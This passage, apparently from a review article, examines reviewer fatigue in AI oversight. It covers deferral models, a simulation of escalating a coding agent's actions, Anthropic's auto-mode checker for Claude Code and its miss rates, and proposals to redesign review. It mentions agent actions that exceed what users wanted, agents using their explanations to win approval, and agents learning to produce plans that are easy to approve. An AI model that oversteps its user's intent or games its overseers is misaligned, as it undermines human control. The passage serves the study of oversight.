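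FALCON also can't be used to decide when to give someone a break, because its fatigue count never falls during a session. A simulated person who sits idle while the AI handles 50 cases is as tired afterwards as before, and recovers only between sessions. Zhang and colleagues left out recovery within a session to isolate the effect of handing over cases, but scheduling breaks would require knowing how fast people recover.

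### A disputed mammography figure

As a check against real behaviour, Zhang and colleagues cite radiologists whose "recall" fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings. The word can mean either the share of women whom readers call back for more tests, as in breast screening, or the share of real cases that a system finds, as in machine learning, which doctors call sensitivity.

Zhang and colleagues almost certainly mean sensitivity. Their caption calls the figure the "correct recall rate", which would be an odd name for a rate that includes false alarms. Their source is a study of a self-assessment test set, not of live screening. Cowley and Gale (1997), in *Time-of-day effects on mammographic film reading performance*, found that performance fell after 70 or 80 minutes but did not vary significantly with the time of day. In their paper on the seven readers, Taylor-Phillips and colleagues say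 that study found a rise in specificity, the share of healthy women whom readers correctly clear, and a fall in a second measure. The paper misprints the second measure as specificity too, but only sensitivity fits their explanation that readers came to need more evidence before recalling anyone.

If so, the figure is a poor match for FALCON's curve, which describes overall accuracy. Suppose 40% of the cases in a test set are cancers, sensitivity falls by 12 points and specificity rises by 8. The readers have changed their threshold, but overall accuracy stays the same because the reduction in false alarms offsets the additional misses.

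### Tracking a person's recent answers

A standard fatigue curve will be wrong for someone who tires early or recovers after lunch. In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) give their program a record of whether the person's recent answers were right, so it can adjust however the person's accuracy changes.

Mou and colleagues compared their method with one that ignores time. For picture labelling, they used the accuracy curves of three real annotators, and the gains were 3.3, 2.2 and 0.9 percentage points. When they replayed the annotators' actual answers, the gains were 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, though the smallest could be due to chance. On chest x-rays, a simulated radiologist got worse during each day and partly recovered after midday. The system's ability to separate scans with and without a finding rose from 0.79 to 0.84, on a scale where 0.5 is chance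 and 1 is perfect. They had exaggerated the decline to make differences between methods easier to see, so the size of this gain means little. For hate speech, with three invented patterns of change, the gains were 0.9 to 1.4 points.

The program's benefit came mostly from learning when each annotator would get worse, not from tracking recent answers. When the annotators followed the pattern that the program had seen in training, removing the record of their recent answers reduced accuracy by at most 0.36 points. An employer that knew when a reviewer tends to get worse could get some of the same benefit by scheduling the hardest cases for the reviewer's best hours.

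The record mattered more when a person's accuracy dropped unexpectedly, but the program learns only from the cases it sends. If it stops sending cases to someone who did badly before lunch, it gets no data showing that they are accurate afterwards. Mou and colleagues suggest sending an occasional case to check. Someone also has to establish whether each answer was right, and for AI output this often can't be done the same day. Planting known errors would avoid this problem. Mou and colleagues also warn that employers could use such records to monitor individual workers.

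### When escalating more lets more through

A guard that decides which of an agent's actions to escalate also decides how busy the reviewer will be. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Emre Turan simulates the consequences with 125 actions by a coding agent. Turan had labelled 83 of them as dangerous, of which 31 called for a block and 52 for a person's approval. The simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first C reviews. Each review after that lowers the reviewer's reliability by two percentage points, until it reaches 20%:

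r(n) = max[0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C)].

With a capacity of 25, the guard does best by escalating 64% of the actions, and 42% of the dangerous ones get through. If it escalates everything, 57% of the dangerous ones get through. With a capacity of 50, 22% get through at the best escalation rate and 39% get through if the guard escalates everything.

The assumed decline produces this shape. The next table compares results with and without it. It is based on the assumptions that a guard escalating 80 of 125 actions (64%) picks out 70 of the 83 dangerous ones, and that dangerous actions are spread evenly through the reviewer's queue. These assumptions are simpler than those in Turan's simulation, so the results differ a little.

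| Reviewer | Dangerous actions let through, 80 escalated | Dangerous actions let through, all 125 escalated |
|---|---|---|
| Always catches the danger | 16% | 0% |
| Always catches 65% | 45% | 35% |
| Declines after 25 reviews, as Turan assumes | 46% | 52% |

If the reviewer's catch rate did not fall as reviews increased, escalating more actions would always catch more dangerous ones, even with an unreliable reviewer. But the extra 45 reviews lower that rate from about 65% to 48%, and only 13 of the 45 actions are dangerous. The result also depends on the guard's skill. If the guard chose its 80 actions at random, about 59% of the dangerous ones would get through, and escalating everything would be better even with a reviewer who tires.

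Turan acknowledges that the shape follows from the assumption and is not a finding about people. The assumed decline is also severe, from perfect reliability to 20% within 40 reviews. Real reviewers make mistakes from the start, and some, like the mammogram readers, may decline very little. An organisation would have to measure its own reviewers' decline before working out how much to escalate.

### Automating approvals or redesigning the job

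One response to limited attention is to stop asking people to approve routine actions. Anthropic took this approach with auto mode, which screens Claude Code's actions in two stages. A fast filter flags actions that might be dangerous, and a slower stage uses reasoning to check the flagged actions. Both stages receive the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use explanations to get an action approved.

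In Anthropic's early tests, the two stages together blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by its staff's agents. They missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true share could be from about 9% to 30%. An employee had refused each of the 52 actions or someone had flagged it later, so the test leaves out any that nobody noticed.

Anthropic's best argument is that the alternative to automatic checks is the review people actually do, not careful review. In its later experiment, auto mode blocked 89% of dangerous commands and the testers 13.6%. Automatic checks could also make it more worthwhile for people to look. Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous. Out of 100,000 actions, a system with the early error rates would stop 83 of the 100 dangerous ones and about 400 harmless ones. If a person reviewed everything it stopped, about one case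 in six would be dangerous. The person would have good reason to check each one, and would no longer be looking for something very rare. However, the other 17 dangerous actions would go ahead without anyone seeing them. (In practice, auto mode usually tells the agent to find a safer way, and brings in the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.)

Mitchell and colleagues are more concerned about what happens to people who no longer do the routine work. They draw on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 "irony of automation", that the more a system does by itself, the more its operators lose the skills and awareness they need when it fails. A developer who gets one request a week may have little idea what the agent has been doing or what the command would change. If an agent's developers also train it on users' approvals, careless approvals could teach it to produce plans that are easy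 to approve without much thought.

They therefore want companies to design agents around the needs of the people overseeing them. An agent could finish a logical unit of work and show all its changes together, instead of asking about one command at a time. Employers could have reviewers regularly do the task without AI, and give a break or retraining to anyone who misses planted errors. Scheduled breaks, rotation and planted errors don't rely on reviewers noticing their own fatigue.

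The evidence that using AI erodes these abilities is still early, and some of it comes from self-reports or from tasks such as essay writing. The measures Mitchell and colleagues list have not been tested as a programme. The mammography records provide little evidence that enforced breaks help people who read at their own pace.

The two positions partly overlap. Mitchell and colleagues recommend automatic checks for anything that doesn't require judgement, and Anthropic says that auto mode is no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes systems. Anthropic's own analysis suggests that users are still needed to confirm what they have agreed to. In most of the misses it examined, the checker recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, the checker might take a request to "clean up" a proposed change as permission to overwrite the project's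 history, when asking the user one question could settle the matter.

An experiment lasting several months could test both arguments. Researchers would randomly assign developers to approve every command, to use automatic checks, or to combine automatic checks with the changes Mitchell and colleagues propose. They would plant simulated dangerous actions, some recognisable from the command alone and others only by comparing the command with the user's request. They would then count how many of these actions got through under each arrangement and measure how much harmless work each one delayed. If Anthropic's argument is right, far fewer would get through with automatic checks than with approval of every command.

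At the end, all the developers would face the same unusual failure with the automatic checks switched off. With about 80 people in each group, the researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 80% to 60% in the share who handled it correctly. If the developers who had relied on automatic checks did as well as those who had approved every command, there would be much less reason to worry about lost skills. If they did clearly worse, but did better with the redesigned agent than without it, companies would have a reason to pay for the redesign as well as the checks.
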